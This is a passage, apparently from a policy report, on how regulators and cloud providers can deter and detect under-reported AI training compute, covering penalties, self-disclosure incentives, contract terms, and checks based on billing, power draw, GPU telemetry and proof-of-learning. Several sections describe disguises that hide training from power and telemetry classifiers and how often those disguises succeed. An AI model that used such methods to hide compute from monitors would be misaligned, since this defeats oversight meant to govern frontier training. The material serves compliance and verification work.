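|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developer with turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | 12% |
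| New York, later violations | $3 million | 40% |
| California; New York, first violation | $1 million | 67% |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 99% |

The comparison overstates the chance of detection California needs, because its duties are lighter than the EU's. If complying there cost only $200,000, a 17% chance would be enough. But authorities may impose much less than the maximum fine, and a customer will base its decision on the fine it expects.

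A smaller penalty can deter customers just above the threshold because they can cut back instead of lying. The customer in the earlier example that needs 8.0 million GPU-hours gains only $1 million from a false report, so at a 20% chance of detection a penalty of $3 million is enough. The American remote-access rule is harder to enforce this way because a restricted company that expects BIS to refuse it a licence would lose the whole rental by reporting honestly. If 1,000 H100s are worth $1 an hour each to the company, that is $8.76 million a year, and F would have to be about $35 million.

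A fine also deters a customer only up to the value of its assets. A shell company with $3 million in assets can lose at most $3 million, so the chance of detection would have to reach 67% before it paid K willingly. Under a flat fine, a customer that has already decided to lie risks nothing extra by lying more, so part of the penalty should rise with the amount of compute the customer left out.

Frequent reports help if each one brings an independent chance of detection. A 5% chance every month gives a 46% chance over a year, but if the same blind spot protects the customer each time, the yearly chance stays at 5%.

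### Charging less for coming forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain why authorities might offer a lower penalty to people who report their own offences. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction, s, on any offender it finds. Anyone who admits the offence pays a smaller sanction, r, and avoids the examination. Offenders accept this offer if r is no more than p × s. If the authority sets r at exactly p × s, the expected sanction is the same as without the offer, so people offend just as often, but the authority no longer spends money examining those who have confessed.

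For example, 100 customers might have contracts large enough to cross a training threshold, and 40 might actually cross it. A check costs $50,000, and the regulator checks one customer in five. Without reports, it makes 20 checks for $1 million. If the 40 customers report themselves, it checks 12 of the other 60 for $600,000, and each of those 60 is as likely to be checked as before. Handling reports also costs money, and Kaplow and Shavell's formula puts the break-even point in this example at $12,500 a report.

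Arun Malik independently reached a similar result in a 1993 study of pollution, but noted a drawback. A regulator that relies on self-reporting audits less often but punishes more often, because every offender who reports is penalised. If punishment is expensive, self-reporting may save nothing. Robert Innes later added an advantage of self-reporting, that offenders who come forward early can also repair the damage. The equivalent for a compute threshold is a developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities before release, rather than after somebody discovers how large the model is.

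The theory does not carry over to compute thresholds unchanged. Training a large model is not an offence, and K is the cost of safety work that legislators wanted done, so a regulator cannot set it at p × s. What the regulator can adjust is how it treats a customer that missed the deadline and now wants to report. If this customer pays K plus a reduced penalty, R, it will come forward only when

R ≤ p × (K + F) − K

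With F at $8 million and a 20% chance of detection, the right-hand side is zero, so the customer needs a full pardon. With F at $13 million, the regulator can charge up to $1 million for lateness. The chance of detection might later drop to 10%, once the customer has returned its chips and the provider has deleted its readings. Silence would then cost $1.5 million on average, which is less than K, so even a full pardon would not persuade the customer to report.

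A discount can also be too generous. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people offend when their benefit exceeds the smaller of r and p × s, so a very low r attracts new offenders. Pardons that stay available during an investigation are particularly risky. Suppose that customers learn of three out of four investigations early enough to confess without penalty. A silent customer then has a 15% chance of paying K, a 5% chance of paying K + F and an 80% chance of paying nothing. The penalty needed to make it report on time rises from $8 million to $32 million. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction while the authorities have little evidence and a small one after they have built a case. A provider could follow this advice by ending the discount on the day it first asks a customer about a discrepancy.

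They also consider why some offenders stay silent even where reporting reduces the penalty. The reduction may be too small, people may underestimate the risk of being caught, and some don't realise they have broken the rules. Others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. A developer that has never added up its training runs may not know it has crossed a threshold, while one that has placed half of them with a second provider may expect to escape detection. A lower penalty would do little to make either one report.

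Experience with such discounts is not very encouraging. The US Environmental Protection Agency lowers punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared these disclosed violations with those found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting. The number of disclosures would therefore be a poor measure of a compute scheme's success, because customers might admit to minor lapses such as late forms without disclosing large models.

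### What BIS offers companies that confess

BIS uses several of these incentives. Its remote-access rule invites self-disclosure, and its May 2026 guidance pointed companies to the same procedure. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

Since September 2024, BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty, according to Mondaq's *BIS, OFAC Issue New Rules On Voluntary Self-Disclosures, Penalty Determinations, Recordkeeping* (2024). In the formula, this raises F for companies that knew of a violation and kept quiet, but not for those that never noticed it.

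The reward for disclosure became harder to predict at the same time. BIS used to publish percentage ranges for some penalty reductions. Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* reports that BIS removed them because it thought they had confused companies about what they were entitled to, and that enforcement staff now weigh all the factors at their discretion. This makes it hard for a company to compare r with p × s. The two recent fines described earlier offer a rough guide: Bosch, which reported itself, paid a quarter of the legal maximum, while Applied Materials paid all of it. If those fines were typical, reporting would lower the expected fine for any company that put its chance of detection above 25%. But two cases are far too few to establish a rate, and a company that had relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services would probably expect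 to pay less than either.

BIS also rewards companies for reporting others. Under the 2024 changes, a disclosure of someone else's conduct that leads to enforcement counts as exceptional cooperation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process And Penalty Guidelines*. A chip supplier negotiating over its own violation therefore has a reason to report a data centre, and a data centre in the same position has a reason to report its customers. A customer that stays silent has to consider the risk that another company in its supply chain will report it.

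Data centres that need a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving restricted companies must tell BIS whom they have been serving when they apply. If one restricted company used more than half of a centre's compute, BIS already regards the past shipments of chips as violations. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would lift, so an applicant can't be sure what it is admitting to.

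### When silence is bad news

A provider can sometimes learn from a customer's refusal to answer. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if people can prove a fact but cannot fake it, sceptical readers can push nearly all of them to disclose it.

Suppose 100 customers have rented the same number of chips for the same period. Twenty have used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a model, and there are twenty each at 7, 9, 11 and 13 × 10^24. All have logs that would prove their figure, and the provider assumes that each silent customer has used the average amount for silent customers. If everyone is silent, the average is 9 × 10^24, so the customers at 5 and 7 show their logs to get a better rating. The average of the rest is then 11, so the customers at 9 show theirs. That raises the average to 12, which gives the customers at 11 a reason to show theirs too. Only the customers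 at 13 are left, and the provider can infer their figure from their silence. With a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the process can stop once the customers at 9 have shown their logs, because a customer at 11 gains nothing by proving that it isn't at 13. Every customer under the threshold has reported by then, so the provider can treat silence as a sign of being over it.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down when some people have no evidence to disclose. If half the customers at each level never kept a log, customers with bad news can hide among them. Those at 5, 7 and 9 with logs still come forward. The 50 without logs and the 20 with logs showing 11 or 13 stay silent, and they average about 9.9 × 10^24. The provider would then assume a silent customer is just under the threshold, even though many are over it. If only a tenth of customers lacked logs, the silent customers would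 average about 11.6. A provider that wants to draw conclusions from silence should therefore first make logging a condition of large contracts.

The American presumption of knowledge makes this inference part of the law. National Law Review quotes the rule as covering a data centre that is "declining or being unable to provide information". Grossman and Milgrom's argument supports applying the presumption to a centre that declines, since one with no restricted customers would normally be glad to say so. It does not support applying the presumption to a centre that is unable to answer, because inability is the innocent explanation for silence that Dye described. Such a centre may have signed confidentiality terms with its customers, or rent to a reseller that will not name its customers.

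BIS can still defend treating inability and refusal to answer alike, because excusing inability would give data centres a reason to avoid learning who their customers are, whereas the presumption gives them a reason to find out. The burden falls mainly on honest centres with poor records. The presumption also works only on centres that want more chips. A centre with all the hardware it needs can refuse to answer its supplier and lose nothing until its next order.

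### What a provider can impose by contract

Kaplow and Shavell note that their reasoning also applies to private contracts, and give the example of an employer that is more lenient towards staff who admit to petty theft. A cloud provider can use four main sanctions of its own.

| Contract term | How it raises the cost of a false report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Ties a named officer to specific facts | Deters only if someone can prove it false and act on it |
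| Deposit | Gives the provider money it can keep without suing | Ties up an honest customer's cash |
| Higher rates after a late correction | Charges for delay | Can discourage the correction itself |
| Suspension of service | Stops the customer's work | Costs the provider its revenue |

Specific statements work better than general promises. American licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China provide a model. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters must submit a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and a list of intended remote users in certain countries. It is much easier to prove that a list omits a name than that somebody broke a promise to obey the law. A false signed statement can also lead to government penalties, because American export regulations forbid false statements to BIS, even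 through another company. A data centre can tell its customers that it will pass their ownership statements to its chip supplier, which may give them to BIS.

Deposits are harder to make large enough. Renting 2,048 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour costs about $9.8 million. If the chance of detection were 20%, the deposit would have to be $8 million, about four-fifths of the rental price. A 10% deposit would be easier to sell to customers, but by itself it would deter a false report only if the chance of detection were at least about 67%. Combined with a $1 million state fine, it would lower the chance needed to about 50%.

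Large customers accept deposits in related markets. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, describes a settlement that data centre companies and others proposed in Ohio in October 2024. It included collateral, exit fees and minimum monthly bills for new power loads above 50 megawatts, with the collateral and exit fees depending on demand and contract length. These terms secure payment for the power a customer requests. A deposit against false reports is harder to enforce, because the provider must show that a statement was false before keeping the money.

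If a provider charges a higher rate for every late correction, a customer that discovers a mistake has a financial reason to stay silent. The provider should charge the higher rate only for corrections made after it has queried the customer, and accept earlier ones free or for a small charge that grows with the delay.

Suspension is the provider's strongest sanction, but how well it deters customers depends on the market. During a shortage, the provider can rent the chips to somebody else the same week, while the customer may wait months for replacements. When chips are plentiful, the customer can move and the provider is left with idle machines, so the threat is less believable. The provider also needs to be fairly sure that a report is false, because cutting off an honest customer during a training run could do more harm than a false report.

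Even together, these terms are much weaker than a state's powers. A provider can take a deposit and refuse further service, but it can't fine a customer 3% of its worldwide turnover, stop other companies from selling it chips or prosecute anyone. Courts in England and the United States also generally refuse to enforce contractual charges that are far out of proportion to the interest they protect. Providers' penalties can therefore mostly only supplement the state's, but providers can do more to raise the chance of detection, by auditing customers and checking their reports against the provider's records.

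### Leaving room for honest mistakes

Checks sometimes wrongly condemn honest customers, and heavy penalties make those errors expensive. Suppose a provider examines a quarter of the customers that report figures below the threshold and detects 80% of the false reports it examines, so that a false report has a 20% chance of being detected. If the provider also wrongly condemns 5% of the honest reports it examines, each honest customer has a 1.25% chance of an undeserved penalty. With a penalty of $8 million, that costs an honest customer $100,000 on average. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, where the incentives work perfectly, everyone the authority punishes for a false report is innocent, because all the guilty have already confessed.

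One way to protect honest customers is a safe harbour, a rule that exempts them from penalties if they meet certain conditions. If the only condition were that the error was small, say within the Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates, a customer that had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24, an error of about a fifth, and call it a bad estimate. It would face no penalty and would pay K only if somebody found out, so it would always do better to underreport. The safe harbour would therefore remove the deterrent for the customers closest to the threshold.

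The exemption is safer if it depends on how the customer arrived at its figure. The customer would agree on a method and a way of measuring utilisation before training, keep the logs and report what the method produced. If the method later proved wrong, the customer would comply with the law from then on and pay no penalty. This protects a customer whose software miscounted, but not one that switched to a more convenient method in the final month.

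Correction windows let customers fix mistakes they find themselves. For example, a provider could accept any correction without charge within 30 days of the monthly report, unless the provider had already raised the issue. BIS has a similar procedure for minor or technical violations, such as immaterial filing errors and accidental lapses in record keeping. Companies can send a short account and combine a quarter's violations in one submission, and BIS aims to settle them within 60 days. If a company isn't sure whether a violation is minor, BIS tells it to use the fuller procedure for significant ones.

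Honest customers make fewer false statements when they can report a range. The earlier reporting form asks for low and high cases, so a customer that forecasts between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 and ends at 1.05 × 10^25 has not misreported. It must update its report when it learns that the high case is likely, and the penalty should be for failing to do so. Without that duty, a customer could give a range that straddles the threshold and never update it.

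### What Danish tax audits found

The best evidence on how people respond to detection and penalties comes from taxation. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. They chose half at random for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups.

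The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that third parties also reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

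Danish tax reporting fits the penalty formula well. A Dane who understates a salary is almost certain to get caught, and at a 95% chance of detection, a penalty of about a twentieth of the gain is enough. The chips and hours on a cloud contract are like the salary, because the provider has its own record of them. Utilisation, number format and work done on other machines are more like cash earnings, which are harder to check. A compliance lead can expect fairly accurate answers about chips and hours from almost everyone, and should save threats and audits for the other questions.

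A Danish employer usually gains little from helping a worker evade income tax, but a cloud provider may own part of a developer or depend on it for much of its revenue. A third party's record deters false reports only if the third party would hand it over. The experiment also covered tens of thousands of taxpayers, whereas only a few companies train models near the legal thresholds. Those companies have lawyers and much more at stake, so they may weigh the odds of being caught more carefully than the average taxpayer.

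Kleven and colleagues also used jumps in Danish tax rates to measure how much more people evade tax when they have more to gain. Higher rates increased evasion, but the effect was small compared with the effect on legal tax avoidance. If developers behave similarly, costly duties at a threshold will lead more of them to keep their models under it than to lie, and penalties for false reports won't change that.

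### Customers that leave for a less strict provider

One objection to heavy penalties is that customers will switch to providers that require less reporting. There is some evidence for this, since Chinese companies that could no longer buy advanced chips apparently rented them in neighbouring countries instead. Those companies wanted access to chips, a stronger motive than avoiding a form, but the episode shows that customers can move their computing across a border fairly easily.

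A customer can escape a contractual penalty by changing provider, so a provider that demands a large deposit while its competitors demand none will lose business. It may lose dishonest customers first, since they are the most likely to forfeit the deposit, and they will then gather at the least strict providers. A penalty set by law still applies after a customer changes provider. For example, an EU developer that trains its model abroad still has to notify the Commission if it offers the model in Europe.

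A customer can change its chance of being caught by moving to another provider. Suppose honest reporting costs $2 million, and a customer caught hiding a model must pay that plus an $8 million legal penalty. If the chance of detection is 20% at a strict provider and 5% at a lax one, hiding a model costs an average of $2 million at the first and $500,000 at the second, so a customer that intends to lie would pay up to $1.5 million to switch. If the penalty were $38 million, hiding would cost an average of $2 million even at the lax provider. That is as much as honest reporting costs, so a dishonest customer would gain nothing by moving there. Heavy penalties can therefore reduce such moves if the law imposes them on everyone.

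Larger penalties do more to drive away honest customers. With a 1.25% chance of a wrongful finding, a $38 million penalty costs an honest customer $475,000 on average. A provider that examined a quarter as many customers, with the same error rate, would cut that to about $119,000, and an honest developer could reasonably prefer that provider. Regulators that raise penalties therefore also need to make wrongful findings rarer.

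Governments can also put pressure on the countries that customers move to. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for foreign governments that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower export control status for the country. These threats have less force where data centres can use chips from other countries, and the rule lets the same restricted customers use American data centres. BIS can act only if it learns that a country is tolerating evasion, which is hardest where nobody asks customers questions.

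## Checking reports against billing, power and hardware data

Penalties deter false reporting only if someone is likely to detect it. A provider can make detection more likely by comparing each report with evidence it already holds. To limit the intrusion, it can check its own paperwork first and look more closely only if questions remain.

| Evidence, from least to most intrusive | Reported items it can confirm or refute | What it leaves open |
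|---|---|---|
| Contract and bills | Number and type of chips, rental dates, aggregate TPP | Whether the chips did any work |
| Allocated chip-hours | The most compute the customer could have used | How close the customer came to that ceiling |
| Power and network readings | Idle time; whether machines worked together | How many operations the chips did |
| Telemetry from the chips | Rough utilisation; whether the work looks like training | Which model the work was for |
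| Proof of the workload, supplied by the customer | Training compute and number format of a declared job | Whether the customer also ran something else |

Providers could use most of this evidence now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records, coarse power monitoring and the classification of cooperative customers' workloads as already deployable. Tamper-resistant counters that record a chip's operations are much further off. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them.

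### Bills and chip-hours

For the American remote-access rule, the contract is nearly enough to determine aggregate total processing performance (TPP), because TPP doesn't depend on what the chips are used for. Closer monitoring matters only if the customer relies on the exclusion for recommender systems.

For the training laws, the provider can calculate a ceiling on the customer's computing, and allocation records give a more accurate ceiling than the contract. Suppose the customer with 2,048 H100s for 100 days received only half the chips for the first 40 days because of a late delivery. Its ceiling at 16-bit precision falls from 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.40 × 10^25. If it still reports 7.0 × 10^24, it is claiming 50% utilisation instead of 40%, and the provider can check that against its own measurements.

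The ceiling also shows which customers need no further checks. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes more than 30,000 H100s, and few customers rent that many. Heim and colleagues recommend using this kind of estimate to identify the customers that matter to a regulator. They also point out that a provider knows which of its machines can exchange data, and so which could have taken part in the same training run.

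### Power and network readings

A chip draws much less power when idle than when working, so power readings are a good check on reported idle time. The customer in the example says its chips were idle for 20 of the 100 days and ran at 50% utilisation on the other 80. If the racks drew their usual working power on those 20 days, the report is probably wrong, and the total could be about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

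Power is much less useful for counting operations. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, and the chip's clock speed and voltage, so the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case of 116%, which is above 100% because chips work faster in some formats than in others. That worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule designed to avoid detection could hide at least 41%.

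The share falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work and impose the strictest conditions the researchers considered. If the A100 figures carried over to the 2,048 H100s, a share of 0.41 would leave room for 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work, enough to take the customer from 7.0 × 10^24 to well over the EU threshold. A share of 0.059 would leave room for about 1.0 × 10^24. The researchers assume an opponent who controls everything except the meter. An ordinary cloud customer controls less, so a provider can probably limit hidden work somewhat more tightly.

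Power readings can also show what kind of work is running. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that tracks this cycle as its timing drifts. In simulations with a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1%.

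The researchers also tried eight disguises. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise raised the compute needed for the same training result by between 93% and 267%. For the 100-day rental, which costs about $9.8 million, 93% more compute would add over $9 million, far more than the hypothetical $2 million cost of complying with the law. A developer with only a small excess to hide would pay proportionately less, so this cost deters large concealment better than small.

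All the power data in this study came from a model of a data centre, and other equipment with a similar cycle also sets off the detector. A regulator would want measurements from a working site before relying on the detector.

Outside observers have less evidence than the provider. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the size of the load does not by itself identify an AI site. The distinctive traffic of a training run also stays on the internal network, which only the provider can see. The provider can therefore test a claim that a cluster is only serving a finished model to the public. Serving should produce steady traffic to and from the internet, while training produces heavy traffic between the machines and little outside them.

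### Comparing the two FLOP counts

A regulator can also compare a developer's figures with one another. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based and a model-based count of their computing, which should roughly agree. In earlier research they cite, the two counts differed by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders had to guess some of the inputs.

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times between the hardware-based and model-based counts as implausible, and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. For the 2,048 chips, the hardware count at 40% utilisation is 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model-based count were ten times higher, the chips would have had to run at four times their peak speed, which is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. If it were ten times lower, the chips would have averaged 4% of peak speed for 100 days, far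 below the usual range for training. That might have an innocent explanation, such as chips that spent most of the period on other work, but the developer should be able to document it.

The tenfold test is too coarse to enforce a threshold. A developer that used 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 9.5 × 10^24 is off by a factor of only 1.3, well within the range expected from honest reports. The test finds missing phases of training and invented figures, but under a threshold developers mostly have an incentive to understate by a small amount. When two counts differ by a factor of between two and ten, the sensible response is to ask for the inputs behind each.

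Developers can also pass the test by falsifying all their inputs consistently, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. A third count from an independent source makes this harder. They suggest calculating hardware hours from energy consumption, which the EU's AI Act already requires developers to document. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, including the building's overheads, the 100-day run would consume about 4.9 gigawatt-hours. If the developer documented only one gigawatt-hour for the model, the regulator could ask how the other four-fifths was used. Another suggestion is to estimate compute from a model's test results, since performance tends to rise predictably with scale. Better data or methods could also explain a surprisingly good model, so such a result would justify little more than a closer look.

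The European Commission is better placed than a provider to make these comparisons because it can demand the developer's documents. The provider can supply a record of chips, hours and energy that the developer did not write. However, around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU may struggle to compel their operators to hand over these records. Erben and colleagues therefore raise the option of encouraging developers to request the records from their providers and submit them as proof of compliance.

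### Classifying work from the chips' own readings

If bills, power and network traffic leave doubt about whether a customer is training a model, the provider can look at the chips' telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific computing or video rendering.

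They then trained a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Training a language model takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, which helps the classifier.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on 30-second stretches of runs it had not seen before. It recognised 98.9% of real training (its recall) and mistook 3.06% of other work for training (its false-positive rate).

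The researchers also ran five rounds in which they disguised training and then improved the classifier in response. The hardest disguises were designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. It recognised between 43% and 87% of the training hidden this way when it had no earlier examples of the disguise, and all of it once it had been given some. It also recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several GPUs at once. That result is encouraging for laws that apply to very large models, although the experiment used at most eight GPUs in one machine.

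These results may not hold for customers' real work. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, or five minutes each on average, and the researchers chose the workloads themselves. Heim and colleagues raised the same concern about earlier classifiers that had reached 95% accuracy, because real customers' software and hardware vary more than a laboratory's.

Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody can tamper with the readings. This is reasonable when a provider checks a customer that controls only its own software, but less so when the customer rents bare machines and installs its own operating system. The assumption fails when a regulator checks a provider that is also the developer, or its close partner, because whoever runs the machines could alter the readings. In that case, Rahman and Tajdari would require chips that protect and sign their own readings, which Kimpson and colleagues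 say do not yet exist.

### Measuring from outside the chip

A verifier can avoid trusting the operator's readings by taking its own. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables that power an Nvidia H200. The probe belongs to the verifier, and the operator's software cannot change its readings. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

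The study included another 680 recordings of disguised training. When tested on disguises it had not seen, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the fourth disguise raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The study covered only one GPU. A probe also requires physical access and probably someone on site continuously, which a provider can arrange far more easily than a regulator can.

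Two months later, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took a different approach on the same type of chip. Kimpson first recorded the current while the chip did the work its operator had declared, then flagged any current that looked different. The method needs no examples of forbidden work, and it suits a scheme built on customers' reports because it tests the report itself. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of training, including disguised training, and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

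An alarm from this monitor means only that the work is undeclared, so an undeclared physics simulation could set it off too. The recording also has to cover all the declared work and contain no hidden training. When Kimpson left out one kind of declared work, the monitor raised constant alarms, which at least made the fault obvious. When training ran during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and test the monitor on known training. Recording on several days also helps, because a monitor that used a short recording from one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

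The method would produce too many alarms if a provider ran it separately on every chip in a large cluster. At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 2,048 chips would produce about 230 alarms an hour. A provider would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them. Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip.

### Why a flag should start a question

Even a very accurate classifier is often wrong when it flags something rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 20 of whom are training models, and apply Rahman and Tajdari's rates to whole customers. The classifier correctly flags 98.9% of the 20, or about 20 customers, and wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 980, or about 30. About 60% of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it misclassifies only about 3% of customers. That share would be lower if training were more common.

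| Customers training, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |

The calculation is simplified, because the rates are for 30-second stretches and a day contains 2,880 of them. At 3.06%, a GPU running only inference would have about 88 stretches a day wrongly flagged as training. A provider would therefore flag a customer only if much of its work looked like training over many hours. This would remove scattered errors, but an unusual inference job that looks like training all the time would still be flagged.

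Even a correct flag rarely means that a report is false, since training a model is legal and most customers who do it will say so. If 18 of the 20 correctly flagged customers had declared their training, the remaining flags would cover 2 customers who hadn't declared it and 30 whom the classifier had misjudged. Only about 1 in 16 flags that contradicted a customer's report would then be correct, and both of those customers could be far below any legal threshold.

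A flag should therefore prompt an inquiry rather than a sanction. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the consequence is a report to a regulator. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation without implying that anyone has broken the rules. Suspending all 32 customers would harm the 30 who had reported truthfully, while writing to all 32 would take little effort.

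When the classifier flags a customer, the provider should follow up with a different kind of evidence, because running the same classifier again will probably repeat any mistake. The provider can look at the size of the cluster and its outside traffic, then ask the customer to explain them. A customer that serves a finished model can show how many requests it answered. The provider can also adjust how readily the classifier flags customers. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers.

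### Proof supplied by the customer

Sometimes a report can be checked only if the customer proves what it ran. In one approach, proof-of-learning, the customer keeps a record of how the model changed during training, and a verifier re-runs randomly chosen parts of the training to check that they give the recorded results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets two conditions for such a proof. Running the declared job must produce the claimed results, and nobody should be able to produce a convincing record without doing the work. The provider's count of chip-hours helps with the second condition because it puts an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used to fake a record.

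A valid proof can confirm the training compute and number format of the declared job, which no outside measurement does well. It doesn't cover other jobs on the same chips, so the provider still has to account for the remaining chip-hours. It is also unclear how far such proofs can be trusted. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues titled *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The 2026 paper's own system, EVOLVE, produces proof of the operations that ran inside a confidential virtual machine, a rented machine whose contents the provider can't read.

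Developers would prefer to prove how much compute they used without showing anyone their data or model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, could in principle allow this. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the developer first commits to its training data and finished model, and auditors can later request particular calculations on them. But according to the survey, training is much harder to prove than inference, because it is long and involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds that the extra calculations in training greatly increase the proof system's workload. Providers cannot yet rely on such proofs for a model near 10^25 FLOP.

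Special hardware might make reports cheaper to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding processors that turn receipts for individual steps into a summary of, for example, the kind of workload that ran. If software can't produce the summary, a verifier's representative could read the receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they could remember. This is close to an on-site audit, and a provider would need a contractual right to insist on it.

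### What the readings cannot show

None of the electrical readings shows what the work is for. A classifier may detect that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model will recommend videos or write software. Under the American rule, whether a restricted customer needs a licence can depend on that purpose. For finer classification, Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which distinguishes families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the tool it relies on adds 1,200% to 5,300% to running time.

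Telemetry also can't show whether two training runs belong to the same model, which matters when a threshold counts a model's total computing across runs. It can't prove that a run produced a model either. Kimpson's monitor flagged a run that discarded every update to the model, just as it flagged ordinary training.

Chip readings don't show who owns a customer or whom it is working for. A well-disguised shell company and an honest startup running the same software would look the same in the readings, so providers have to establish ownership through know-your-customer checks. The readings also cover only the provider's own machines, and a customer may have done the rest of the training elsewhere.

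### Privacy and trade secrets

Rahman and Tajdari's method never reads a customer's code, data or model, so a provider can use it without breaking its usual promise not to look at them. Such monitoring still exposes commercially valuable information, because power and utilisation readings can show when a customer starts a major training run, how often the run crashes, how efficiently the customer uses its chips and how many sit idle.

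Detailed physical measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and internal numbers of AI models from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model processed it. Recording less detail is one protection. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate of their own recordings to a 256th, their classifier's accuracy fell only from about 97% to 95%. A provider could use the lowest rate that is accurate enough for its purpose and store the classifier's result without the recording.

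The provider will still need some evidence if it later questions a report. A reasonable compromise is to delete the raw readings quickly and keep hourly summaries of power and utilisation until the customer can no longer face a penalty. The summaries would still be sensitive, so the provider should keep them from its sales staff and any team that builds competing models.

Providers often collect such readings already, so many will mainly need to change how they use them. Heim and colleagues recommend that contracts state clearly how a provider will collect, store and use the readings. The contract should also say what happens after the classifier flags something. A customer that knows the provider will ask about a flag before acting on it has less to fear from the classifier's mistakes.

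## Adding up one customer's compute across accounts, resellers and providers

A customer that rents from several companies can give each of them a true report while its total is above a legal threshold.

### Three true reports

Suppose a customer opens three accounts, rents 350 H100s for a year under each, and trains one model on all of them at 40% utilisation.

| | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Training compute |
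|---|---|---|---|
| Each account | 350 | 5.5 million | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All three accounts | 1,050 | 16.6 million | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Legal threshold | | 12 million (US remote access) | 10^25 FLOP (EU) |

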